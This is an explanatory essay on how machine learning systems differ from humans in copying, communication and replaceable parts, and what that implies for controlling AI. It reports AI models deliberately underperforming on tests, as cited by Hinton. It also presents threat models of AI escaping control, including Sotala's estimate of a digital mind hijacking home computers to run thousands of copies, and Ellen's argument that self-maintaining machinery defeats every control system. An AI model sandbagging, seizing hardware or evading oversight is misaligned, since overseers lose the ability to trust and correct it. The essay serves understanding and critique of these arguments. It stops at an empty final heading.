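# How machine learning systems and humans differ in replaceable parts, communication and copying, and what this means for controlling AI

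## The four differences and the terms used to compare them

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The systems behind today's chatbots run on large numbers of near-identical computers, exchange messages over networks and keep what they have learned in files. A human learns with one brain in one body, and passes knowledge on by talking, writing and showing. Writers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have drawn very different conclusions from this contrast, including opposite ones about whether people can keep AI systems under control.

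Suppose a company uses a language model, a system that produces text, to answer its customers' questions. The power supply burns out in one of the servers in its data centre. A monitoring program stops receiving replies from that server, and the software that distributes the work sends new questions to the others. A technician later installs a server of the same specification and copies the model onto it from storage, and the new server does what the old one did. Anything the broken server held only in its working memory is lost, so careful operators also store conversations elsewhere.

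If a hospital's only specialist in rare blood disorders falls ill for three months, the hospital can hire a substitute, who can read the case notes. But the notes hold only a small part of what the specialist knows. They don't capture the sense of which odd test results matter, which the specialist developed over twenty years of seeing patients. The substitute also has twenty years of experience, but with different patients. If the specialist never comes back, the hospital must wait years for a successor to learn the work.

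These two cases involve several differences. *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023), an essay on whether people could ever control advanced AI, lists four of them in a footnote on the word "machinery".

| Difference | The machine | The human |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts | A technician can swap a failed component for another of the same specification. | A surgeon can replace a hip or a kidney, but nobody can replace a brain. |
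| Adding processing capacity | An operator can connect more chips and run a larger model, or more copies of the same one. | An adult's brain cannot grow beyond the skull around it. |
| Communicating over distance | Programs on different continents can send each other large amounts of data directly. | A person must put a thought into words or gestures, and a listener must work out what it was. |
| Copying what was learned | An engineer can copy a trained model's file to another machine. | A person must teach, and the pupil must learn it again. |

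Ellen's comparison is about the unaided human body. A telephone carries a voice across an ocean, but it doesn't let the caller talk any faster.

Other writers group the differences in other ways. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive in human thinking to three limits: little time to learn, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to transfer the contents of one brain to another. These limits compound one another. Griffiths remarks that a learner that could send its experience to another copy of itself might not lose much by being killed. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys what a mind running on a computer might gain over a human one, but notes that copying helps only where there is hardware to run the copies, and that nearly all the other gains, apart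 from faster hardware, require a mind that is easy enough to modify. Unlike Griffiths and Sotala, Ellen treats replaceable parts as a separate difference, because the essay is about machinery that would one day maintain itself, largely by replacing its own parts.

### What a trained model consists of

Most current systems are neural networks, which are built from a great many simple units of arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

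y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that is also set by training. During training, a program compares the network's output with the output it should have given and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times on enormous amounts of data. When training stops, the weights, a long list of numbers, hold what the network has learned. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a disk you can hold in one hand.

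To run the model, software loads the weights into the memory of chips designed for fast multiplication, and the chips carry out the arithmetic on what the user has typed. Each running copy is called an instance. With enough chips, an operator can run a thousand instances from the same weights, each handling a different conversation. Two instances may answer the same question differently because each works from its own conversation so far and most systems select words partly at random.

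The instance runs inside other software, which stores the conversation, blocks certain outputs and may let the model search the web or run programs. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz distinguishes the properties of the model from those of the joint system, which is the model and this software together. The same weights can do more if the software lets them act on other programs, and less if a monitor checks the model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The joint system's abilities determine its effects on the world, so a limit on an AI system can be in the weights or in the software around them.

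With so many layers, it is not obvious which one a person means by "the AI". Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks which one a user is talking to in a chat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, says it could be the model, the hardware serving it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, or a thread that runs from one piece of hardware to the next. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares this to Amazon's shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but which the customer uses as a single cart that keeps its contents. The question doesn't arise with a human colleague, who has only one body. With a machine, the answer matters in practice, because turning off one server may not end the conversation, and ending the conversation does not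 change the model.

Virtualisation means separating a program from the particular machine that runs it. It depends on standardised hardware, with parts made to one specification so that one can replace another and run the same program. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) puts the boundary between software and hardware at the instruction set architecture, a fixed definition of the commands that a type of chip must carry out. Chips that differ inside can run the same program if they implement the same definition. Ellen uses chemistry to explain why hardware parts are interchangeable. Chips are made of material that hardly reacts at everyday temperatures and pressures, so their parts keep their shape and one can behave like the next, whereas the molecules in a living body are always splitting, moving and bonding again.

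### Why a digital copy is exact and a lesson is not

Computers store every number as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Suppose a circuit represents 1 as 1 volt and 0 as zero volts, with the dividing line at half a volt. If interference lowers a 1 to 0.9 volts, the next circuit still reads it as a 1 and outputs a full 1 volt, which removes the error. Analogue copying, such as copying one cassette tape from another, has no such correction. Each copy keeps the noise of the previous one and adds its own, so after n copies with independent noise of typical size σ, the typical error has grown to σ√n. Digital copying resets the error to zero at every step, as long as no single disturbance is large enough to push a voltage across the dividing line.

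Files are sometimes damaged during copying, so engineers use checksums to detect errors. The sending computer calculates a short number from the file by a fixed rule, and the receiving computer applies the same rule to what arrived. For example, suppose a file contains the numbers 17, 200 and 45, and the rule is to add them up and keep the remainder after dividing by 256. The sum is 262, so the checksum is 6. If the 45 arrives as 44, the receiving computer gets 5 instead, and because the checksums differ, it requests the file again. A plain sum misses errors that cancel out, so real systems use more elaborate rules. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that random damage goes unnoticed is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which an engineer can treat as zero. Copying a model's weights therefore produces an identical set of numbers.

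A brain stores learning largely as changes in the strength of the connections between its nerve cells. Those strengths are useful only within that brain's wiring, and no two brains have the same wiring. Even a complete list of one person's connection strengths couldn't be copied into another person's brain, because the connections wouldn't match. No one has an instrument that could read such a list from a living person or write it into one, either. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because what it has learned dies with the hardware that learned it. People get around the problem with language and teaching. Griffiths describes language as a system that lets people come closer to copying information across brains. It still isn't copying, because the pupil hears sentences and must build their own connections.

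### Terms for learning, sending and growing

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained model to a task or a way of behaving. A law firm might take a general language model and train it for a few more hours on the firm's own letters. The weights change slightly, the firm saves the new weights, and every instance that loads them writes in the firm's style. Fine-tuning is a form of learning, and the copying happens afterwards, when someone moves the changed weights to another machine. Ellen's example of fine-tuning as copying learned information combines these two steps. Engineers can also try to apply only the changes to a different model, or train one model to imitate another's outputs, but unlike copying a file, neither method guarantees an exact copy.

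Two quantities describe a channel of communication. Bandwidth is how much information it carries per second, and latency is the delay before a message or its answer arrives. Roughly,

time to deliver a message = latency + size of message ÷ bandwidth

A van full of disks has very high bandwidth but also high latency, while a telephone call has low bandwidth and low latency. Sending the 140-gigabyte model above over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second takes 112 seconds, so a latency of a twentieth of a second makes almost no difference. Sending a thousand-bit question over the same link takes a ten-millionth of a second plus the latency, so almost all the waiting is latency. The speed of a remote procedure call, in which a program asks another machine to run a function and waits for the result, therefore depends heavily on latency when the messages are short. *Living Together* (Lawrence,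 2017) calls the ratio of computing power to bandwidth the embodiment factor. An intelligence that computes a great deal but can communicate little of it has a high embodiment factor, and Lawrence describes it as "locked-in".

Embedded cognition here means information processing viewed as the work of particular physical parts. In a person, these are the cells inside one skull, while in a machine they are chips, memory and the cables between them, which may be spread across several buildings. The phrase comes from Ellen's footnote, where it refers to what a person cannot scale up. Philosophers of mind more often use it for the idea that thinking depends on a creature's surroundings. The term is useful here because it emphasizes that software depends on hardware. Engineers can move a program between machines, but it always runs on some machine, which needs electricity, cooling and space.

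### Two meanings of "bounded"

The word "bounded" has two easily confused meanings in discussions of AI control. One is having a definite physical extent. A reader of *The Control Problem* asked why people can toilet-train an infant but could not persuade a civilisation of intelligent machines to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered, in part, that an infant is "one physically bounded individual" who grows to adult size over two decades and then stops, and cannot connect new parts.

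In the other meaning, a system is bounded if people have kept its effects within limits. Mateusz uses the term this way. A Bounded AI may have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, where it is also constrained, and the less certain its makers are of those bounds, the more they need to be able to interrupt it. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them on cell cultures or small lab-grown tissues. A trustworthy outside party, either a human or an automated system that is not an AI, must check each experiment before it goes ahead, and the assistant must lack the persuasive skill and knowledge of computer engineering that would help it get out of its domain.

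Neither meaning implies the other. A chess program may run on ten thousand machines, with more added every day, and still only play chess. A laptop running a computer virus has clear physical edges, but it may do harm around the world. Humans are physically bounded and machine learning systems are not, but this alone does not show that the systems are harder to keep within limits.

### Four views and where they part

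Hinton is the best-known advocate of the view that digital systems have a decisive advantage in learning, because many copies can learn different things and pool the results, which people cannot do. Ellen, who credits the reasoning to the philosopher Forrest Landry, argues that machinery able to produce and replace its own parts would escape every method of control and eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm works towards a target that someone else has supplied. On a fourth view, the features that alarm Ellen are reassuring, because people can inspect a stored model, test thousands of copies, stop them and restore an earlier version, none of which anyone can do with a person.

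People on all four sides could accept most of the table above, but they disagree about how much each row matters in practice. They disagree about whether one machine part can really replace another, and about who would make the spares if people stopped making them. They also disagree about how much more a system can do when its owner doubles the hardware, once the parts must spend time waiting for each other, and about how much of the data that machines can send is useful to the receiver. Weights can be copied exactly between identical models, but it is disputed whether learning also passes between models that differ. Finally, they disagree about whether the ease of copying makes a model's weights impossible to recall once their owner loses control of them, or whether people can find and correct copies as fast as they spread.

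## The case that machines can pool what they learn and people cannot

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital models are probably a better form of intelligence than brains. Engineers can copy these models so that every copy behaves identically. On a panel at CBMM, a centre at MIT that studies brains and machines, Hinton recalled that he had been thinking about analogue computing as a way to save energy when he had "an epiphany" that the digital models already in use might be better than brains. He thinks digital intelligence needs too much energy to have evolved, so people had to build it.

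### From mortal hardware to pooled learning

Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that people designed digital computers to follow instructions exactly. This takes a lot of energy and requires precise manufacturing, but it lets the same model run on physically different machines, so its knowledge survives the loss of any one of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal. *hinton living with alien beings*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, records his joke that many churches claim to do resurrection but computer scientists actually can, though only for digital things.

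Engineers could instead stop separating software from hardware and build computers that work more like brains. A digital circuit needs roughly 256 (16 × 16) single-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers. An analogue circuit can multiply in one physical step, because the current through a component equals the voltage across it times its conductance. Analogue chips would use less energy and be easier to make, since their parts would not have to be identical. A learning procedure would adjust each device until its own irregular parts gave good answers. But those adjustments would suit only that device, which is why Hinton calls such computation mortal.

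The owner of a mortal computer could save some of its knowledge by training a newer machine to imitate its outputs, much as a pupil imitates a teacher. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". Digital models can avoid it because thousands of identical copies can each train on different data, and a program can then average the changes to their weights and apply the result to every copy. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

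Digital hardware also allows backpropagation, the procedure behind today's models, which Hinton considers a better way to learn. The basic problem in training a neural network, as he explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), is deciding whether to increase or decrease the strength, or weight, of each connection. A crude method is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the answer improves. With a billion weights, a single round of adjustments would take a billion runs. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in the output and finds all billion adjustments with about as much computation as a few runs.

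A network with only two weights in a row shows what backpropagation needs:

output = w₂ × w₁ × input

Suppose the input is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, so the output is 6, and the right answer is 5. If the program lowers w₁ by 0.01, the output falls by 0.03, because w₂ multiplies the change by 3. To correct w₁, the program needs the value of w₂. A digital computer reads it from memory. In an analogue device, nobody knows exactly how each irregular part behaves, so the calculation goes wrong, and the errors multiply as it passes back through more layers. In 2022 Hinton proposed one way around this, the Forward-Forward algorithm, in which each layer adjusts itself according to its own activity and no error has to travel backwards. But he still holds that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

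Hinton infers from these two advantages that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. In mid-2026, when he was 78, he told a summit in New York that AI would overtake human intelligence within his lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). He expects digital minds to be less susceptible to religion and war than people, because they are immortal and did not evolve. But he thinks it unlikely that people could stop a digital super-intelligence that wanted to take control, so he thinks the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to.

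### How copies combine their weight changes

Suppose two copies of a model have a certain weight at 1.0. One copy trains on medical textbooks, and its errors call for an increase of 0.2. The other trains on court judgments, and its errors call for a decrease of 0.1. The average of +0.2 and −0.1 is +0.05, so the program sets the weight to 1.05 in both copies. Each copy has now changed in response to text it never processed. For n copies the rule is

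new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) ÷ n

Neither copy got the exact change that training on its own data produced, but both can benefit because the program repeats the process many times, and because many weights matter a great deal for one subject and hardly at all for another. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and has to reach 1.2 for the medical questions, while training on the legal text doesn't change it. In the first round the changes are +0.2 and 0, which average to +0.1, so the weight goes to 1.1 in both copies. In the next round the medical copy's change is the remaining +0.1, and averaging brings the weight to 1.15. After ten rounds the weight is within 0.0002 of its target in both copies, so the copy that trained on court judgments has the medical adjustment too.

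By the same arithmetic, averaging dilutes a lesson that few copies have trained on. If only one of a thousand copies has the medical text, each round closes a thousandth of the remaining gap, and after a thousand rounds more than a third of the original gap is left. Engineers can compensate by taking larger steps, but only up to the point where training becomes unstable.

Averaging also requires the copies to start each round with identical weights. If they exchange changes after every step, the result is the same as if a single model had learned from all the data, so a thousand copies learn roughly like one model processing data a thousand times faster. But averaging networks that have trained separately can destroy what they have learned. Suppose one network uses its first unit to detect cats and its second to detect dogs, and another network does the reverse. Both work well, but their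 average has two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. Any two brains are mismatched in this way from birth, so averaging their connections would not combine what they had learned.

In *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, another set of lecture notes, Hinton contrasts the trillions of bits the copies exchange each time they synchronise with the 100 or so bits in a sentence. Even one trillion bits would equal ten billion sentences. A person who spoke a sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need almost 1,600 years to say them.

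These two figures measure different things, though. The trillion bits are the size of a file of weight changes, which may contain a lot of repetition and noise and takes time to send between machines. The 100 bits are an estimate of the information in a sentence after allowing for what a listener could have guessed. "The bridge is closed" is a very short message, but it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the roads. Machines can exchange far more data than people can, but they don't necessarily learn ten billion times as much from each exchange.

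### Objections about parallel learning and backpropagation

Hinton gave a version of this argument in Cambridge in May 2023, in a lecture titled "Two Paths to Intelligence" (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, responded by criticizing its claims about parallelism and backpropagation. Without those claims, a digital model would still be easier to back up than a brain, but Hinton would have no reason to expect it to learn more.

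In the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, a physicist's column titled *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that Hinton makes sharing sound instant when he compares digital copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The physicist writes that today's chatbots do not learn from their users in real time. Developers do nearly all the training before they release a version. A chatbot seems to learn during a conversation because software stores what the user has typed and supplies it again with the next question, while the weights stay the same. Turning conversations into useful weight changes would take further work, and the AI does not send the new weights to every server by itself.

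This is a fair correction to the image of the 10,000 people, and it matters for control. As long as developers decide when to train and what to train on, a harmful lesson from one conversation doesn't enter the weights of every other copy unless someone includes it in training. But Hinton's main claim still holds, because a model can pool a great deal of learning during training even if it learns nothing afterwards.

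The physicist also disputes Hinton's statement that the copies do exactly the same thing. Differences in chips, the software that drives them and the timing of parallel calculations can alter the results, partly because computers round numbers. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 0.4s together before adding 1000 gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. Over trillions of operations, such differences can change a chatbot's answer. They affect pooling much less, because every copy receives the same new weights at the end of each round, so the discrepancies don't build up.

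Another objection in the column is that training on one server's data may lower a weight while training on another's raises it. Averaging always settles such conflicts, as it did with the +0.2 and −0.1 above, but it may settle them badly. If one hospital's records are accurate and another's are full of mistakes, a plain average gives both the same influence. A doctor who read both sets might notice that they disagreed and try to find out why. Developers have to do that work in advance, when they choose and clean the data.

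The claim about backpropagation is harder to assess, because nobody knows what learning procedure the brain uses. Hinton compares backpropagation with the analogue procedures that people have found so far. The brain's procedure may be better than any of these, and people learn many things from very few examples. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played over 30 million games before the match, as Lawrence notes in *Living Together*. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 8,000 years to play that many.

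Hinton's own evidence concerns a different measure. On the CBMM panel he said that digital models can pack far more knowledge into far fewer weights than people can. Both observations can be true, because backpropagation may be better at fitting a huge amount of data into a limited number of weights, while the brain, with its many connections and short life, may be better at learning a lot from a little data. Pooling helps most where there is plenty of data to share, and much less where each experiment depends on the result of the last one or where only a few examples exist.

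### What Sotala's list adds

A decade before Hinton's epiphany, Sotala listed copying and sharing among the advantages of digital minds, along with faster hardware, self-modification and freedom from human biases. The list covers any mind that runs on a computer, including an "upload", a human mind transferred into software, which no one has yet made. Four of the advantages concern what digital minds could do together, and some of these depend more than others on minds that do not yet exist.

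| Advantage | How it would work | What exists already, and what does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copyability | An operator copies a skilled worker as quickly as a file, whereas a child needs two or three decades to become productive. | Engineers already copy models. The largest economic effects need a model that can do a person's whole job. |
| Co-operation | Copies with the same goals and no self-interest work together without cheating one another. | This needs minds whose makers can reliably choose their goals. |
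| Communication | Copies share the same concepts, so they misunderstand each other less and can send more than words. | Programs already exchange data quickly. Joining two minds so that they exchange thoughts directly remains hypothetical. |
| Transfer of skills | A mind that has mastered a skill turns it into a module that others can install. | Engineers can copy a whole model with all its skills. A module for one skill works only if that skill is separable from the rest. |

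Sotala puts numbers on copyability. Raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years, while copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware to run it. If the mind couldn't buy hardware, it might steal some. Sotala starts from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their home computers to science. Its 290,000 computers together performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3.4 × 10⁹ each. He supposes that future computers are a hundred times faster, that a mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, and that it can hijack as many computers as the best criminals of the time. One study had put the largest hijacked networks at 350,000 machines, which gives

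350,000 × 3.4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,000 copies

On these assumptions, each copy would occupy about 29 home computers. The estimate leaves out the time the computers would take to send each other intermediate results over the internet, which might make the copy very slow.

Digital minds might co-operate perfectly if they lacked the self-interest that makes co-operation hard for people. If a flood wall protects a thousand farms, every farmer benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the others. Sotala argues that makers could build digital minds without this kind of self-interest, especially if many copies existed and losing one hardly mattered. Uploads might not have that advantage, since they would start with human motives. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that owners would keep making copies until the wage a copy could earn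 fell to the cost of its hardware. Being easy to copy might then leave minds worse off if they co-operated no better than people do now.

Identical weights don't guarantee common aims either. One instance of a chatbot may have instructions to negotiate for a buyer while another has instructions to negotiate for the seller.

Sotala also considers an objection from James Bach, who argued that companies, churches and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On that view, advanced AI would make organisations stronger without changing their nature. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people to do more things at once, but it can't make them think faster. He adds that an organisation becomes less efficient as it grows, and that small groups inside it can use it for their own purposes. He thinks organisations have none of the four advantages in the table.

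That last claim is too strong, because people have been sharing knowledge for thousands of years. In a later talk, *How Do We Cope with Rapid Change Like AI/ML?*, Lawrence describes how people in the city of Uruk began to record transactions on clay over 5,000 years ago, which let them keep track of more than they could remember. A training manual does some of what Sotala expects a skill module to do. A printer can make a million copies of the manual, but each reader must still learn the skill.

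A post for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, examines Sotala's evidence under the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis". "Decisive" is a strong word for this evidence, and Sotala himself treats how far digital minds could realise these advantages as an open question.

### Lawrence's ratio of computing to communication

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, also thinks that communication is the basic difference between people and machines, but he draws a different warning from it. In *Living Together* he made these rough estimates of the embodiment factor, his ratio of computing power to bandwidth, for 2017, where a flop is one arithmetical operation on a number that may have a fractional part:

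| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 10 gigaflops (10¹⁰ operations per second) | about 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) |
| Communication | about 1 gigabit per second (10⁹ bits) | about 100 bits per second |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about 10¹⁶ |

He compares a human to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels, which has an enormous engine but can put very little of its power onto the road. The computer is more like a go-kart, with a small engine and tyres that can handle its power.

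A desktop computer from 2017 is a poor guide to the machines that run today's models. Suppose a chip for training AI performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and can send 4 × 10¹¹ bits per second to machines elsewhere in the data centre, which are realistic round numbers for the mid-2020s. Its embodiment factor is then 10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹), or 2,500. Over a faster direct link to the chips beside it, at 7 × 10¹² bits per second, the factor is about 140. By Lawrence's measure, the chip is considerably more locked-in than the old desktop, because it improves on the desktop more in arithmetic speed than in communication speed. The human figure is still four trillion times the chip's 2,500.

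The ratio divides operations by bits, so its size depends on how one converts between them. In the later talk Lawrence counts 64 bits for each operation, which makes the desktop's factor 640 instead of 10. The factor would change again for a chip that worked with 16-bit numbers. The comparison between humans and machines still holds as long as the conversion is the same for both.

The later talk expresses the factor as the time needed to communicate one second's worth of computation, which is 20 minutes for a computer and 5 billion years for a person who communicates 2,000 bits per minute. Lawrence (2026) showed the same figures to a sceptics' group in Bedford, with a further column for someone limited to 6 bits per minute, who would need 15 trillion years. That limit recalls the position of Jean-Dominique Bauby, the French editor who dictated a memoir by blinking after a stroke paralysed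 him.

These figures are rough. If each of a person's billion billion calculations counts as 64 bits, the 5 billion years become about 61 billion. Cutting the rate from 2,000 bits per minute to 6 should lengthen the time about 333-fold, but in the table it grows 3,000-fold. A tenfold error hardly matters when comparing minutes with billions of years, but it is a reason not to use these figures in further calculations.

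The estimate for the brain is much less certain. Lawrence took his exaflop from a study of how much computing power it would take to simulate a brain, and he adds in a footnote that nobody can do this yet because nobody understands how the brain works. In the later talk he also mentions a 16-petaflop weather computer as a stand-in, which has about a sixtieth of an exaflop's power. Sotala's survey reports estimates from 10¹¹ operations per second, for a program that did what a mind does by its own methods, to 10²⁵, for a simulation that kept every relevant detail. If humans communicate at 100 bits per second, these estimates give them an embodiment factor between 10⁹ and 10²³.

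Lawrence also measures brains and computers differently, counting the operations a computer delivers but the operations another machine would need to imitate a brain. Simulating a chip transistor by transistor would take far more operations than the chip delivers, so measuring computers the way he measures brains would raise the machine's factor too. Still, even the lowest estimate for humans, 10⁹, is 400,000 times the figure for the training chip. Lawrence is probably right that people can share far less of what they compute than machines can, but the 10¹⁶ figure could be wrong by a factor of millions in either direction.

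A low embodiment factor isn't a sign of intelligence, since a thermometer that transmits every reading has a very low one. Lawrence accepts this and says that an entity able to share everything it thought would arguably be no more than a sensor for other entities.

### Why Lawrence fears intelligence that is not sentient

Lawrence argues that people can say so little of what they think that others have to guess the rest. In *Living Together* he retells a scene that a screenwriter described to him. A man knows that his partner's mother is seriously ill. He comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence and starts making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows what has happened. Hardly any information has passed between them, but they understand each other because each has a detailed idea of the other's mind and of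 their own. Lawrence speculates that consciousness may come from this need to model oneself and other people.

Computers don't need to guess in this way, since they can send each other almost anything they have computed. The programs Lawrence had in mind in 2017 chose which advertisements, news stories and posts people saw. They had simple goals, such as predicting whether someone would click on an advertisement, and worked by recording what millions of people saw and did. With enough data, they could predict a person's choices without understanding that person's reasons.

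He calls this kind of machine intelligence System Zero, after the common division in psychology between System 1, which is fast and largely unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System Zero acts on the impulses of System 1, often without people consciously noticing. If people tend to read articles that confirm their prejudices, the program shows them more. This can happen without anyone planning it or the program wanting anything. The program gives people what they want at that moment, even if on reflection they would prefer to be better informed.

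This is why Lawrence concludes that people should fear non-sentient intelligence more than sentient intelligence. He thinks people are used to dealing with other minds, because they can imagine what a friend or a rival is thinking and can keep some of their own thoughts private. A person's freedom partly depends on that privacy, which human society protects through slow communication, trust, forgetting and short lives. System Zero bypasses these protections because it collects information about people through a fast channel, and they don't sense its presence as they would another person's.

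Hinton now disagrees with Lawrence about whether the machines are sentient. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said he believes AI models are already conscious. His evidence is that models sometimes perform worse on purpose during tests, or ask whether someone is testing them, and that researchers describe such models as "aware". Critics reply that a model could recognise a test without experiencing anything. Neither man's argument about communication depends on the answer. Whether or not the machines are conscious, a program can average the weights of a thousand copies, and a program that selects news stories can exploit people's habits.

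Hinton worries about the goals a powerful system might have, while Lawrence worries about what a system with no goals of its own will do when its owner profits from people's impulses. Lawrence recommends that people learn how closely their privacy is connected to their freedom, and that researchers study human biases so that designers can respect them instead of exploiting them. He also wants developers to give machines a kind of self-awareness, so that they can explain their decisions in terms people understand. Chatbots have gone some way towards this since 2017, because they give reasons when asked. It is much less clear whether those reasons are the ones that produced their answers, and the programs that choose what people see online still mostly give no reasons.

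## The case that replaceable parts make AI impossible to contain

Lawrence fears programs that harm people without wanting anything. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry think that machinery could wipe people out in the same way, once it no longer needs anyone to maintain it. *The Control Problem*, which Ellen published in June 2023, summarises the reasoning of Landry, whom Ellen calls a mentor. The argument applies whatever goals the makers give the machines, even protecting people.

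Ellen compares the search for a way to control such machinery with the search for perpetual motion. Inventors tested new designs for centuries, until physicists showed that none could work. Ellen argues that AI researchers should find out whether their own problem has a solution before they spend more money on it. Someone would have to define "control", "general AI" and "safe" precisely, then reason from well-tested premises to see whether controlling a general AI and staying safe contradict each other. Ellen defines the terms and outlines the argument, but omits the formal reasoning to keep the essay short.

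### From standard parts to extinction

Put in order, the premises are these:

1. Chips are chemically inert, so manufacturers can make parts to one standard. (How closely real parts meet it is a question for engineers.)
2. Standard parts make virtualisation possible.
3. Operators can therefore copy code to new machines, replace broken parts and keep adding more. Machinery has no natural adult size.
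4. Every part wears out, so machinery that maintains itself must make its own replacements. Its parts then form a changing population, because new hardware differs slightly from old, code changes as it learns, and existing parts connect in new ways.
5. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or spread. Over time these variants become more common.
6. No control system can detect and correct all such effects, even one inside the machinery itself.
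7. The conditions that help machines last and spread are lethal to humans.

Ellen and Landry conclude that the machinery would gradually change the planet to suit its own parts, and that people would die as a side effect.

The sixth premise rests on the account of control in *The Control Problem*. A control system, on this account, has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will happen next, compare the result with the values it is meant to protect, and correct any difference. It then has to start again, because the correction has effects too. Failures compound across the steps. If each of the five steps deals properly with 95% of the harmful effects that reach it, the whole loop catches about 77% of harmful effects (0.95⁵).

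### Selection without a plan

Ellen calls the process in the fifth and seventh premises substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material that something is made of. The idea is that the machinery's effects on the world converge on what its material parts need, whatever the machinery was originally for.

AI safety researchers more often discuss instrumental convergence, which concerns planning. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers, so both might plan to get them. A developer could in principle prevent this by giving the AI different goals. Substrate-needs convergence involves no such plan. Suppose a fully automated factory has a hundred cooling units running slightly different software, and one version happens to run its fans harder. The chips near that unit last longer, so the factory keeps them in service and copies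 the unit's settings to new ones. Some years later every unit runs this version, and the factory draws twice as much water from the river, though nothing in it had the goal of taking more.

Even a small advantage adds up if generations are short. Suppose one part in a million is a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of the variant to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 each time:

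ratio after n generations = 0.000001 × 1.01ⁿ

It reaches 1, meaning half of all parts, after about 1,390 generations. That would take almost 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but 116 years with hardware that reproduces every month.

Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives four reasons for the figure but no calculation. Hardware factories can turn out new parts in days to months. Code spreads with very little movement of matter. Machine "life" would start with useful functions already written by people, whereas the first living cells started from nothing. The present Earth is very far from what machines need, so they would have a lot to change.

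Ellen uses *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, to illustrate how a small variant could redirect a capable system. The parasite changes an infected rat's brain so that the rat no longer fears the smell of cat urine. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The rat's far greater capability doesn't protect it. Ellen adds that the comparison is flawed because a variant in a machine population could benefit the other parts as well as itself. Selection would then tend to remove the safety mechanisms that people had built in, because they would slow the machinery's growth.

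### Machinery that makes its own parts

No present AI system makes its own replacements, so the argument from the fourth premise onwards is about something that does not yet exist. Ellen defines general AI as self-sufficient learning machinery, which needs no people to operate, maintain or produce its parts. By this definition, GPT-4 was somewhere between narrow and general AI. A company that automated everything from mining to repairs would be a general AI, even if none of its programs was especially intelligent.

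A data centre today depends on people who mine copper, run chip factories and mend power lines. If they all stopped work, its machines would eventually fail and not be replaced. Selection already acts on AI models, but through people, since companies copy the models that customers pay for and drop the others. A variant that harmed its customers might still spread for a while, as harmful products often do, but it could not keep spreading after people stopped making chips for it.

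Ellen expects companies to remove this dependence themselves. Electric motors are stronger than arms, chips exchange information faster than people do, and a factory can expand faster than a family. Once machines do physical work, intellectual work and the production of new machines more cheaply than people, employers have little reason to keep people involved. This account of what competition rewards is plausible, but it doesn't show that every human task will disappear. Living cells make their own parts, and no factory comes close to matching them at this.

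The assumption also limits how far the argument applies to the next few years. The argument gives no reason to expect a model running in a rented data centre to escape control, although the model might do so for other reasons. On this argument, people could draw a line before machines take over their own production. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a summary of the theory, concludes more broadly that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it.

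### Copies that check one another

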